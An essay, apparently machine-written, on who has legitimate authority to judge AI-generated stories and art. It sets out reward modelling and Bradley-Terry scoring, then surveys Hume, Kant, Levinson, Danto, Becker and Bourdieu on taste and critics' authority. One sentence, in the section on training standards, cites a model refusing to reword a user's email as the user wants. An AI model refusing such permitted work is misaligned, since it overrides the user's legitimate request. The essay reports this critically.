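# Who is the legitimate judge of AI work in domains of taste

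## What is being decided when someone judges AI work?

Generative AI systems write stories, draw pictures and compose music, and the companies behind them train and rank them on somebody's judgment of what is good. Fiction, painting and music are domains of taste, where people judge quality by their own responses and by argument because no test can settle it with a checkable answer. Philosophers have long disputed who, if anyone, has authority in such domains, and sociologists have studied how critics, publishers and galleries gain it. The dispute now has practical consequences, because a company that wants its model to write better stories must choose whose judgment of stories to train it on.

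*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt asking language models for a short story about neighbours in a city. A young person who works from home keeps hearing a rhythmic noise from upstairs late at night, goes up to complain, and discovers a sad and unexpected reason for it. The prompt also asks for an eventual reconciliation. Suppose a rater has to choose between two fluent drafts. In the first, the neighbour is a widower rocking his late wife's chair. The two drink tea, and the last paragraph explains that cities make strangers of us all. In the second, the neighbour is kneeling over a training dummy, practising the chest compressions that failed to save her son. The narrator goes back downstairs without a word and listens until the noise stops.

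The first draft shows the reconciliation, and some readers will find it warm. The second leaves more out. One rater might call the widower trite and another might call the dummy manipulative. Each could give reasons the other would understand, but neither could look up the right answer.

Anyone can check that 2 and 3 are roots of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by putting them into the equation. A program can do the same, which is why developers can train models on mathematics and code with automatic checkers. *StoryAlign* (2026) contrasts that kind of training, where a rule returns "correct" or "incorrect", with story writing, which has no standard solution to check against.

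The line between correctness and taste falls within subjects as well as between them. In mathematics, a valid proof can still be ugly, and readers care about both validity and elegance. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, studied which answers people accept on a mathematics question-and-answer site. Programs that checked correctness ranked an accepted answer above an unaccepted one at most 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Criteria expressed in words, such as a brief and clear argument, did so about 65% of the time.

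### From a click to a score

When nobody can write a checker for a task, developers use preference learning, which trains a model on people's choices between outputs so that it produces more of what they chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the main version of the method, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people two or more of its responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model does this scoring in place of the human raters, who never read the new responses.

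Raters compare drafts because grading them one at a time works badly. A mark of 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference, as *UniCreative* (2026) points out, and one rater may give an 8 where another gives a 6. But a choice between drafts carries little information. Lambert notes that the chosen response need only be better than the alternatives on the screen. A rater who chooses the second neighbour story may think both are poor.

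To get from choices to scores, most reward models use a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two drafts. If A is the story with the training dummy, B is the one with the rocking chair, and 75 of 100 raters choose A, then 0.75 = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so exp(−gap) = 1/3, and the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.10. Two drafts that split the raters evenly have a gap of zero. Scores of 1.10 and 0 make the same prediction as scores of 101.10 and 100, so only the gap has meaning, and a single score can't be read as a grade.

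The reward model learns such gaps by trial and correction. For each pair in the data, the training procedure computes a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. At a gap of 1.10, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater picked A and 1.39 if the rater picked B. The procedure adjusts the model to lower the average penalty. If three raters in four pick A, the average for this pair is lowest at a gap of 1.10.

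The formula assumes that every draft has a place on one shared scale of quality. If a third draft, C, loses to B 75% of the time, the two gaps add up to 2.20, and the formula predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared them. But readers might prefer A to B for its restraint, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its jokes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities dominating different comparisons, and no set of three scores can reproduce one. Scores also can't show whether 75% means that every rater was unsure or that a quarter of them firmly disagreed.

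People who use the formula mostly know this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation and denies that it makes human values "literally scalar". Lambert calls it a useful approximation that often works well. For taste, however, the results of Ying and colleagues are discouraging. They collected drafts from 20 language models, threw out the roughly 15% with plain defects such as broken grammar or factual errors, and had trained annotators score the rest from 0 to 3. They then built 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better draft. Standard reward models, which turn a text directly into a number, picked that draft 52.7% of the time. On an older test focused on safety, factual errors and instruction-following, reward models reach 95%. The pairs were less evenly matched in length than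 Ying and colleagues claim (preferred English drafts averaged 1,450 words and rejected ones 840), but this should have made the task easier. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better, though unevenly. The best of the three reached 81.8% on the English pairs, and the weakest stayed close to chance on the Chinese ones.

"Accuracy" in that experiment means agreement with 11 annotators whom the researchers hired, trained for eight hours and supplied with a scoring guide. In a domain of taste, every accuracy figure similarly measures agreement with a chosen group of people.

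### Where somebody's taste gets in

Before any rater starts work, developers choose which texts and pictures a model will learn from, sometimes with an automatic filter such as the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores images for their looks. The raters for the most popular language models are now professional workforces, according to Lambert, who gives about $500,000 over six weeks as an example of a smaller contract. Researchers often use online panels. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gathered 31,250 human judgments of open-ended answers through the recruitment site Prolific, and admitted only people whose first language was English. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns that labels gathered in such ways are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

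The instructions given to judges also reflect someone's taste. Ying and colleagues' guide told annotators to consider whether a work of fiction shows the story through action and detail instead of telling the reader what is happening. This rule, familiar from creative writing classes, counts against the widower story, whose last paragraph explains the moral. The guide also called for a clear beginning, development, climax and conclusion, which counts against the dummy story. An annotator who follows the guide is applying somebody else's taste along with her own. Single words in the instructions matter too, at least when the rater is an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. In a pilot for *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), language models compared very short stories, and asking for the "better" story worked but asking for the "more creative" one failed.

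Writing the criteria down can change the verdict even when the underlying judges stay the same. Spangher and colleagues trained two scoring models on Reddit readers' votes for stories. One could use only criteria stated in words or code, while the other also learned directly from the texts. Among 22 stories about a necromancer, the first model's top choice was a master-and-apprentice scene that was half dialogue, and the second's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top choice around tenth. No reader voted on these 22 stories, so the example doesn't show which model chose better.

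Other judgments are made after a model or a text is released. Visitors to the public leaderboard Arena compare two responses and vote for one or call a tie. Editors pick stories for magazines and prize juries give awards, and Spangher and colleagues collected both kinds of decision as preference data. Users press a thumbs-up button or keep one picture out of several. Lambert reports that Midjourney and most other popular image generators offer several versions of each image, and that the companies use people's choices to train their models further. Someone who keeps one of four pictures for a birthday card therefore also has a small influence on the pictures other users will get.

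### Expert, crowd and market

The possible judges in these sources are experts, crowds and markets. Expert judgment is the verdict of trained or recognised judges. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), for example, professional screenwriters compared paired stories and wrote out their reasons, which yielded 500 pairs. Crowd judgment pools the votes of many people without special training. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses Reddit votes to build a training set of 43,827 story pairs, keeping only stories with at least ten upvotes and pairs with a clear difference between the two. Market judgment is what people buy, play or keep using.

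These kinds of judges overlap. A publisher's editor who buys a novel is an expert guessing about the market, and a paying user's thumbs-up is partly a crowd judgment. The distinction is still useful because different kinds of judges reward different things. Spangher and colleagues found this even among academic papers. The features that predict a paper's citations, a sort of crowd vote, agreed only loosely with the features that predict its prizes, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

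### Being right and being entitled

Which of the three is most reliable depends on what the choice is for, because a judge can track one group's taste well and another's poorly. The choices of the best reward model that Fein and colleagues trained matched those of Reddit's voters on 78% of the pairs in their test set. They then used the model to rank AI-written stories, 64 for each of 40 prompts, and showed 46 paid raters its highest- and lowest-ranked story for each prompt. The raters preferred the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. Both the readers and the kind of story had changed, so it is hard to say which caused the drop.

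Legitimacy, the right to have one's judgment decide for others, is a separate matter. The political philosopher David Estlund argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that authority does not follow from expertise, and he calls the contrary belief the expert/boss fallacy. He asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan.

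A magazine would be wise to consult a critic who, for twenty years, has almost always picked out the new stories that readers will still be rereading a decade later. Her record makes her a reliable judge, but it does not entitle her to change the magazine's contents page. The editor has that right because the owners appointed him and writers send him their work on that understanding. His choice is legitimate even if he is a poor, unreliable judge who would choose differently on another day.

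Estlund holds that expertise can justify authority when the claim to it is generally acceptable, even if some unreasonable people reject it. Caplan suspected that this defence of democracy is circular. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he replied that "because I know best", when true, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". His reply doesn't establish the expert's right to judge, but it weakens the crowd's claim, since being more numerous confers no more right to judge than a critic's record does.

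Abiri (2026) similarly argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even when an AI system pursues good objectives and performs well, people can still ask what right anyone had to set those objectives. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Such a belief is evidence about whether a judge has the right to decide, but people can accept a judge who lacks that right or reject one who has it.

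### One critic and one model

Estlund was writing about governments, which can force people to obey. An ordinary critic only advises her readers, who are free to disagree with her or read another critic, so the question of her legitimacy hardly comes up. It does come up when a critic's judgment determines what other people get.

Suppose a developer has the model write several drafts for each request and sends out only the one with the highest score, a common technique called best-of-N sampling. The reward model has learned that 75% of raters prefer the story with the dummy, but because the developer always picks the higher score, that story wins whenever the two drafts compete. If a million users with the same spread of tastes as the raters asked for the story, 250,000 of them would get the draft they liked less. Further training on the scores usually has a weaker effect, since developers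 keep the model close to its starting point, but it pushes in the same direction. No single critic has that effect, and critics sign their reviews, whereas few users could say who rated the drafts behind the story they received. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a model "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

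Some writers describe this as a form of rule. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) accuses AI companies of "private, unaccountable sovereignty" because they define truth and appropriate behaviour for a global audience. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues more carefully that a model's training can subject users to standards they do not share, as when a model refuses to reword an email the way its user wants, and that the people who set the standards are responsible. In its account, whether this amounts to coercion depends on background conditions.

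For taste, the most important conditions are probably whether users have other models to turn to and whether they can easily ask for something else. Users can see when a model refuses, but a user who receives the widower's story has no sign that the other draft existed. Unless she asks for a different style, she gets the default, which is what the model produces when nobody specifies a style. The more users habitually accept the default, the more the choice of judge determines what they get, even though they had no part in that choice.

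## Can a judgment of taste be right or wrong?

Suppose a company sends every user the story with the training dummy because 75% of its raters preferred it. Whether users who disagree have a complaint depends partly on whether they are mistaken about the story. If verdicts on stories can be correct, the company might defend its choice by pointing to good judges; otherwise it can appeal only to numbers or convenience. Much of the modern debate about this goes back to an essay by the Scottish philosopher David Hume.

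### The case that nobody is wrong

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) argues for a standard, but first sets out the view that there can't be one, which philosophers call subjectivism. On this view, an opinion can be right or wrong because it is about something outside itself. If a thousand people hold different opinions about the height of a mountain, at most one of them is right, and a surveyor can find out who. But a feeling has nothing outside itself to match. When people feel differently about a poem, all of them really have those feelings, and no fact in the poem could make one feeling correct. Beauty therefore exists only in people's minds, and nobody has grounds to correct anyone else.

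Subjectivists can accept that people argue about stories and learn from each other. A reader who missed a joke may come to like a story once a friend explains it. But if she gets the joke and still dislikes the story, the subjectivist thinks there is nothing left to argue about. Subjectivism is also compatible with widespread agreement. Almost everyone prefers sugar to quinine because human tongues are much alike, and on this view a person who prefers quinine is unusual but has made no error.

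Relativists leave more room for mistakes. In their view, "this story is trite" can be true or false, but only by the standard of some person or group. A reader can be wrong by her own standard, perhaps because she was tired or mistook a parody for a serious story. Two readers with different standards can contradict each other without either being mistaken. This fits how people talk about films, since they may tell a friend he is wrong about one and then say that everyone has their own taste.

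In *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, Simion and Kelp argue that the way people respond to evidence poses a problem for relativism. Suppose a reader finds the widower's story moving and then learns that several people found it mawkish. If this gives her a reason to doubt her verdict, then the verdict seems to have been about more than her own standard. The argument depends on that "if", and a relativist can reply that other people's reactions give her a reason for doubt only when they share her standard, since their disagreement then suggests that she misapplied it. This reply works well for friends who share her taste. It is harder to say whether the reactions of strangers with quite different tastes should make her doubt her verdict, and relativists and their critics will probably answer differently.

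If subjectivism is true, each person is the only authority on her own response, and an expert can at most predict it. Relativism allows experts within a group. A lifelong reader of haiku may judge haiku better than a newcomer, by the standard that haiku readers share, and still have no authority over people who don't care for the form. Under either view, the 75% figure is a fact about the raters and gives no reason to think the other 25% are wrong. The company may still have to send one draft, and pleasing as many people as possible is a reasonable policy when nobody is wrong, but the company can't claim that the draft it chooses this way is the better story.

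### Hume's true judges

Hume agreed that taste is feeling but denied that all tastes are therefore equal. He thought it as absurd to put the minor poet John Ogilby on a level with Milton as to claim that a pond is as large as the ocean. People say that all tastes are equal only when the works being compared are close in quality. But a verdict that every educated person finds obvious can still be a fashion. Hume thought it just as absurd to call John Bunyan the equal of the essayist Joseph Addison, and today Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress* probably has many more readers than anything by Addison.

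Hume used a story from *Don Quixote* to explain how one person's feeling could be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them, but when the barrel is emptied, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Each kinsman had noticed something real that the other missed, which is a reason to consult more than one such judge.

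Hume believed that certain qualities in works of art naturally please or displease human beings, but that most people miss them when they are faint or mixed with others. He named five marks of a "true judge", someone who does not miss them:

- Delicacy is the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture, as the kinsmen did.
- Practice means long experience of the particular art. It also means going over the particular work more than once, since a first reading is hurried and confused.
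- Comparison means having met many kinds and degrees of quality. Someone who has seen only crude paintings will admire crude paintings.
- Freedom from prejudice means setting aside friendship and envy, and taking the point of view of the audience that the work was meant for.
- Good sense is needed to see how the parts fit together and whether they serve the work's purpose.

For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice, and he thought such people rare. A rater who reads two drafts once, against the clock, does not meet the condition of practice, however good her taste is. A literary critic who marks down a children's story for its short sentences is judging with prejudice.

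Hume also warned that agreement on general terms can hide disagreement about particular works. Everyone praises elegance and condemns coldness in writing, but people mean different things by those words. A scoring guide can hide the same kind of disagreement among annotators, who may all accept that a story should be vivid but disagree about which stories are.

Hume accepted that true judges can't settle every difference in taste. Some differences are blameless on both sides because they come from temperament, age or the customs of a country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One person prefers comedy and another tragedy, and no standard can decide between them. True judges could therefore say that a story is clumsy or confused, but they couldn't tell a reader who likes warmth that she ought to like restraint. The choice between the widower and the training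 dummy may well be of this kind.

### How would anyone find the judges?

Hume himself asked how people can tell true judges from pretenders, and he answered that this is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. His critics have replied that the investigation is circular. Good works are those that good critics approve of, good critics are those with the five marks, and the obvious way to check for the marks is to see whether a critic approves of good works.

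The philosopher Peter Kivy accepted part of this objection in *Hume's Standard of Taste* (1967). He agreed that practice and comparison lead in a circle, because Hume describes them as long acquaintance with beauty and with degrees of excellence, and nobody can check for that without already knowing what is beautiful. But good sense and fairness show up outside the arts, in how a person reasons and how she treats people she dislikes. For delicacy, Kivy turned to an earlier essay of Hume's, which connects delicate taste with "delicacy of passion", a strong emotional response to the events of life. An investigator could look for this response without asking about art.

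Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, accepts Kivy's point about good sense and fairness but not his point about delicacy. Hume recommended cultivating taste as a consolation for people whose delicate passions made them suffer, and the advice would be odd if such people already had delicate taste. Windsor also points out that the key in the wine story proves that the kinsmen could detect iron and leather, but not that a trace of iron makes a wine worse.

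Windsor fills the gap with the test of time. Homer pleased audiences in Athens and Rome, and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Hume took such lasting admiration as evidence of what suits human nature, since fashion, envy and personal acquaintance with an author all fade. Critics can draw rough rules about what pleases from the works that last. They can then see who notices the qualities that please even when they are faint, and trust those people to judge new works.

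In an example of Windsor's, two visitors to the National Gallery in London argue over which of two Caravaggios is better. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* a disciple's far hand is too large for the perspective, which the other hadn't noticed. If this happens with many pictures, the second visitor has good reason to think that the first has more delicate taste. Windsor says the rules give only provisional support, because a distortion that spoils a baroque painting may be fine in a cubist one. The rules are therefore weakest for new kinds of work, where a judge would be most useful.

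The test of time has problems too. Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth, so a careful follower of Hume in 1800 would have thought him minor. Windsor also worries about the painter Thomas Kinkade, whom the public loved and critics did not, and suggests that two more centuries may settle the matter, but someone choosing judges this year can't wait that long.

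The test is also probably not independent of the critics. James Noxon, whom Windsor discusses, pointed out that works survive because the people who care most about art preserve them. Windsor answers that a masterpiece needs general approval, so connoisseurs have no special say. But connoisseurs influence which works the public gets to see. Nobody can approve of a poem that no editor reprinted, so the test still has some of the circularity that Hume's critics described. And if refined taste marks social class, as the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued, the works that lasted may partly reflect the class of the people who kept them.

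Kivy raised the further problem that citing a critic can shift an argument from the work to the critic. Suppose Smith praises a poem and cites a critic who agrees, and Jones replies that the critic lacks good sense. They now have to argue about the critic, and "good sense" is a term of praise as well as a description. Windsor thinks people can check good sense against facts, but he sees a harder question underlying Kivy's, which is why these five qualities are the right ones. Hume relied on universal agreement that they are, but Windsor offers cases that raise doubts. Certain dance music may be best appreciated while intoxicated, which disorders good sense, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without prolonged study.

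Hume's theory thus supports expert judgment in principle, but it supports the people now called experts only if somebody has checked them. Even true judges settle only which verdict is sound. Hume's essay doesn't give them authority over what other people may read, and to assume that it does is what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

### Why care what the critics enjoy?

Even if we found the true judges and they preferred the dummy story, a reader who enjoys the widower's story more might still wonder why the judges' enjoyment should matter to her. The philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard. Riggle (2013), in *Levinson on the Aesthetic Ideal*, explains the theory of value behind Levinson's answer. On this theory, a work's aesthetic value is its capacity to give experiences that are rewarding in themselves. Masterpieces that have stood the test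 of time have plenty of this capacity. Ideal critics are the people able to appreciate those masterpieces fully, so their preference for one work over another is a sign that the preferred work has more to offer. The reader wants rewarding experiences too, so she has a reason to try what the critics recommend and to train her taste until she can enjoy it.

The weak point is the step from the critics' enjoyment to the reader's. Jeffrey Wieand objected that people can't change their taste very much. If he is right, critics can tell a reader that her taste is poor but can't do much to improve it. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* (2010), an essay on a personal website, sides with Levinson and recasts his answer as a claim about prediction. A standard is useful when people's capacities to enjoy a work cluster around a single level, because any reader is then likely to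 be near it. If half of all readers could never enjoy a story beyond 2 out of 10 and the other half could reach 8, the average of 5 would be wrong for every reader. The relevant number is how much people could enjoy the work after some preparation, which a quick poll won't measure. The essay concedes that nobody has settled how much preparation it is fair to expect.

The same essay has a good example of finer perception making someone a worse guide. Some women have four types of colour receptor instead of the usual three, and can see clashing patches in a surface that looks even to everyone else. A decorator with this ability has more delicacy, in Hume's sense, than her clients, and might reject wallpaper that they would have been happy with for years.

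Kieran (2008), in *Why Ideal Critics are Not Ideal*, doubts that people can even find out what an ideal version of themselves would enjoy. A person's character and life history affect how she responds to art, and refining her taste would change her character. If the reader of the neighbour stories had nursed a dying husband, for example, it would be hard to know what she would make of the widower after years of training, and other people's experience of training is only a rough guide.

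Levinson himself worried instead that people who perfected their taste would all end up liking the same things. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas has called such a world a nightmare. Levinson's main reply was that ideal critics can still have favourites among works of equal value. Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, doubts that having a unique taste matters much, since people are usually pleased to meet someone who loves the same books. He makes a different objection using a character called Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is lukewarm about Mozart. An ideal critic tells Oliver how much more he could enjoy if he retrained his sensibility. But the works Oliver loves have become part of his life, much as friends do, and the training might weaken his attachment to them. He could therefore believe everything the critic says about Mozart and still have a good reason to refuse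 the training.

In Levinson's answer, good critics are advisers. Their recommendations give a reader some reason to try a work, and the strength of that reason depends on how much she resembles them. If she makes an honest effort and the promised pleasure never comes, the advice has failed in her case, and she has no further duty to agree. A company could cite Levinson to justify showing people the critics' favourite, but it would be much harder to cite him to justify withholding the draft those people would have liked.

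### A claim on everyone that each must make alone

Immanuel Kant distinguished judgments of beauty from reports of pleasure and advice about where to find it. In his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), as Riggle explains, to call something beautiful is partly to claim that everyone ought to agree, which someone who says "I like this story" does not claim. Yet the judgment rests on a feeling, and it is puzzling how anyone could demand a feeling from other people. Kant answered that people who make such judgments presuppose a "common sense", a shared capacity to respond in the same way. He called it a merely ideal norm, so a survey could not measure it. In a passage that Kivy quotes, Kant describes comparing one's own judgment with the possible judgments of others, more than with their actual ones, to remove the effects of one's private circumstances.

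But people can't rely on the agreement of others to make the judgment for them. Kant gives the example of a young poet who thinks his poem is beautiful and can't be persuaded otherwise by the public or his friends. He may change his mind later, when practice has sharpened his judgment, but he has to see the faults for himself. Anyone who attends to a work and sets aside private interests may therefore judge it and speak as if for everyone. But nobody may judge it on another person's behalf, and that person would not have to give way even if a million people voted the other way.

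Richard Wollheim turned the second half of this into a rule, the acquaintance principle. In the 1980 wording that Hopkins discusses, judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience and can pass from one person to another only "within very narrow limits". On Wollheim's view, you can learn from a friend that a film lasts three hours, but not that it is beautiful. Conceptual art is a difficult case for the principle, because a description of the idea sometimes seems enough to judge the work. Sauchelli (2023) argues that a qualified version of the principle survives such examples.

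Pessimists about aesthetic testimony think people shouldn't form beliefs about beauty on somebody else's word. *My Delicate Taste* (Fileva, 2023) describes two kinds, using Robert Hopkins's names for them. Unavailability pessimists hold that testimony can't supply aesthetic knowledge. Unusability pessimists hold that it may be able to, but that some other norm forbids people to rely on it. One such norm might be that nobody has a right to call a story moving until she grasps what makes it moving. This second position separates reliability from authority. A critic might know that the dummy story is better and truthfully say so, but her readers still wouldn't be entitled to adopt her verdict as their own.

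Optimists point out that people choose films on a friend's recommendation and seldom regret it. According to New Books Network's summary of Jon Robson's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2022), Robson holds that people should treat testimony about art much like testimony about anything else. Pessimists answer that people use a recommendation to decide what to watch, and form a belief about the film's quality once they have watched it. This is often true, but the recommendation is useful only because the friend's opinion is some evidence that the film is good. Robson, in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, also finds a tension between rejecting testimony and trusting the test of time. Someone who concludes that Homer is great because readers have admired him for over two thousand years is relying on other people's opinions.

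The evidence seems to favour the optimists' view that a good critic's word can be informative. It doesn't explain why people still find it odd to say a novel is superb when they haven't read it.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* offers an explanation for why people want their judgments of art to be correct but also want to reach them by their own efforts. These demands seem to conflict, since people who cared only about correctness would defer to experts. Nguyen suggests that appreciation is something like a game. A person doing a crossword tries to get the right answers, but copying them from the back of the book would defeat the purpose, which is to work them out. Riggle's *Autonomy and Aesthetic Valuing* describes this as an inverted structure, because in most inquiry people go through the process to get true beliefs, while in appreciation they aim at true beliefs for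 the sake of the process. One can accept that appreciation is the point without the comparison to games, since a person who wants to appreciate a painting has to look at it anyway. Both views have about the same implication for authority, which is that experts can help other people look at a work but can't do the looking for them.

Nguyen (2023), in *Art as a Shelter from Science*, adds that people avoid inference as well as testimony in matters of taste. They prefer to look at the particular work rather than reason from past evidence about similar ones. He thinks the avoidance of inference and the avoidance of testimony are both social norms that people could have done without. A reward model only infers from past choices, so by these norms its score is a forecast of people's judgments and doesn't count as a judgment of taste.

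This defence of autonomy does less for users than it seems to. A reader who receives the widower's story can still read it attentively and decide for herself that it is trite, so nobody has taken over her judgment, but she can't judge the draft that the company threw away.

### What would count as good judgment?

Suppose a rater prefers the dummy story and her choice will affect what other people read. A follower of Hume would ask whether she has read widely in this kind of fiction, including bad examples, and whether she reread both drafts. A tester could plant small flaws in a text, like the key in the barrel, and see whether she finds them. She would also have to do well on works that have lasted, because finding a flaw doesn't show that she knows how much it matters. Whether real critics would pass is an empirical question, and researchers have measured how consistent expert judges are.

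Levinson's theory calls for a follow-up study of the people who took her advice. The evidence would be that, after giving both sorts of story a fair trial, they found her recommendations more rewarding than what they used to choose. A survey taken before that trial would prove little.

For a subjectivist, the only relevant evidence is about responses, such as whether the rater reports her feelings honestly and would make the same choice next week. A subjectivist would accept a poll of a thousand readers as excellent evidence of what those readers like, but of nothing else. A relativist would first ask whose standard the poll was meant to measure, because even a very large sample from the wrong group would be useless.

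Kant's and Nguyen's standards would be the hardest to meet with data. Kant holds that neither a track record nor popularity can replace a person's own judgment of beauty, and for Nguyen, copying a correct verdict from a prize list misses the point of appreciation. An investigator could still look for signs that a rater hadn't judged the work at all. For example, if her pay depends on matching the other raters, she has a reason to guess their votes, and she may pick the better story without asking whether it is any good.

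## Where do critics and gatekeepers get their authority?

Few professional critics have passed anything like Hume's test of the key in the barrel. People defer to them anyway, often because they hold a position such as magazine editor or museum curator. Sociologists and some philosophers of art think institutions produce this authority. On their account, a critic's judgment counts because other people in her field act on it, whether or not she has the qualities Hume required of a true judge.

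### What the eye can't settle

In 1964 Andy Warhol exhibited stacks of plywood boxes painted to look like Brillo scouring pad cartons. They cost about two thousand times as much as the cartons. In *The Artworld* (1964), the philosopher Arthur Danto asked why Warhol's boxes were art when the cartons in a supermarket stockroom were not. The material couldn't explain it, since the Brillo company could have switched to plywood without making art, and Warhol's boxes would still have been art if he had used cardboard. Danto answered that a theory of art makes the difference. To see the boxes as art, a viewer needs to know a good deal about recent painting and the ideas behind it. He called this background "an artworld" and thought the boxes could not have been art fifty years earlier, when it did not yet exist.

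Danto also imagined two frescoes on facing walls of a science library, each a black horizontal line across the middle of a white background. One painter calls his work *Newton's First Law* and says the line is the path of a particle that no force disturbs. The other calls his *Newton's Third Law* and says the line is the edge where two masses press against each other. Danto counts these as different works, because one shows a single space and the other shows two shapes. A plain-speaking visitor called Testadura protests that he sees only paint, and Danto agrees that there is nothing else to see. Testadura has to learn how to interpret the line, and a finer eye wouldn't help him do that in the way a finer palate helped Sancho's kinsmen.

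According to Danto's argument, people who know the theory and history of art have an advantage only in recognizing what is art. He allowed that the Brillo boxes might not be good art, and he had little interest in who chooses among the things that qualify. If a painting can have or lack each of two features, such as representing something and expressing emotion, there are four possible styles, and each further feature doubles the number. A museum that shows only representational pictures excludes half of these styles. Danto called such a preference "a matter of almost purely sociological interest" because he thought one combination was as legitimate as another, though the preference determines what visitors see.

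The philosopher George Dickie defined a work of art as an artefact that somebody, acting on behalf of the art world, has put forward as a candidate for appreciation. This definition covers Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal, because Duchamp put it forward. Dickie's art world includes artists, museum directors, critics, theatre-goers and anyone else who considers himself a member. Other philosophers asked what would happen if a zookeeper considered himself a member and declared his elephant a work of art.

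### Reasons for a ranking

The sociologist Howard Becker argues in *Art Worlds* (1982) that the zookeeper fails because nobody goes along with him. Becker used "art world" to mean the whole network of people whose cooperation produces art and settles what counts as art. For a symphony, this includes the composer, the players, the hall's managers, the critics and the audience. They can work together because they share conventions, such as which instruments make up an orchestra. In *Art as Collective Action* (1974), Becker observed that conventions make art easier to produce but innovation harder. Concert audiences expect eighty or ninety minutes of music, and union agreements make longer programmes expensive, so the composer of a six-hour symphony would have to persuade many people to go along with it.

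Becker thought that critics and aestheticians, the philosophers who study beauty and art, supply the reasons people use to persuade others to take work seriously. If somebody argues convincingly that jazz deserves the same serious attention as concert music, jazz players can compete for the same grants, teaching posts and halls. Arguments about whether photography is "really" art similarly become heated because the winners get wall space. Becker thought that the theory usually comes after the practice. The art world had already accepted Duchamp and Warhol when Danto and Dickie explained why it was right to. In the early 1930s, jazz players and critics agreed that electrical instruments couldn't produce real music, but they quickly changed their minds after hearing Charlie Christian play the electric guitar.

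The space available also affects the standard for excellence. In 1975 Bill Arnold organised an exhibition of "excellent photographs" on 500 New York buses. Each bus had room for 17 pictures, so he needed 8,500. A museum show of the best contemporary photography at the time would have had one or two hundred. Even if everybody agreed on a ranking of all photographs from best to worst, the ranking wouldn't show where excellence begins. Becker argued that art worlds tend to set the standard so that about as many works meet it as they have room for.

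Becker thought that most judgments of art are reliable because trained people apply similar standards. Jazz players who dislike each other's styles, for example, can still agree on whether a performance swings. He compared them to doctors who reach the same diagnosis from the same findings, and said that Hume described the same thing in his essay on taste. But the course of an illness can show that all the doctors were wrong, and no later event would show that about the jazz players. The players' agreement shows that they have learned a common standard, but not that other listeners should adopt it.

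Becker thought a sociologist should simply observe whom the members of an art world treat as entitled to judge. Museum directors could make photography an art by exhibiting it, or a minor art by showing it in a side room. But other members called the directors ignorant or said they served the rich people in their communities. A critic has authority to the extent that others act on her verdicts, and it is often unclear how many do. Her authority is also limited to her own art world. The Cowboy Artists of America sold paintings through their own galleries while critics in the eastern United States ignored them. Researchers have since applied Becker's approach to AI in workshops with artists in the Persian Gulf.

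Becker's account explains well why people obey a museum director, but it can't settle whether they should, and wasn't meant to. It also suggests that a company can create authority in taste just by treating somebody's verdicts as decisive, for example by training a reward model on them.

### Who learns to like Bach

While Becker studied the people who make and present art, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied the audience and asked why some people's taste carries more weight than others'. *Distinction* (Bourdieu, 1984; first published in French in 1979) draws on a survey of 1,217 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town. In 1963 and 1967–68, interviewers asked them about music, painting and films, and also about furniture, clothes and cooking.

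For one question, the interviewer read out the titles of sixteen pieces of music and asked who had composed each. 67% of people with only a primary or basic vocational certificate could name no more than two of the composers, compared with 7% of those with at least a university degree. No manual or clerical worker could name twelve, but 78% of teachers in higher education could. A strong link with schooling is unsurprising because, as Bourdieu acknowledged, this question was much like a school exam.

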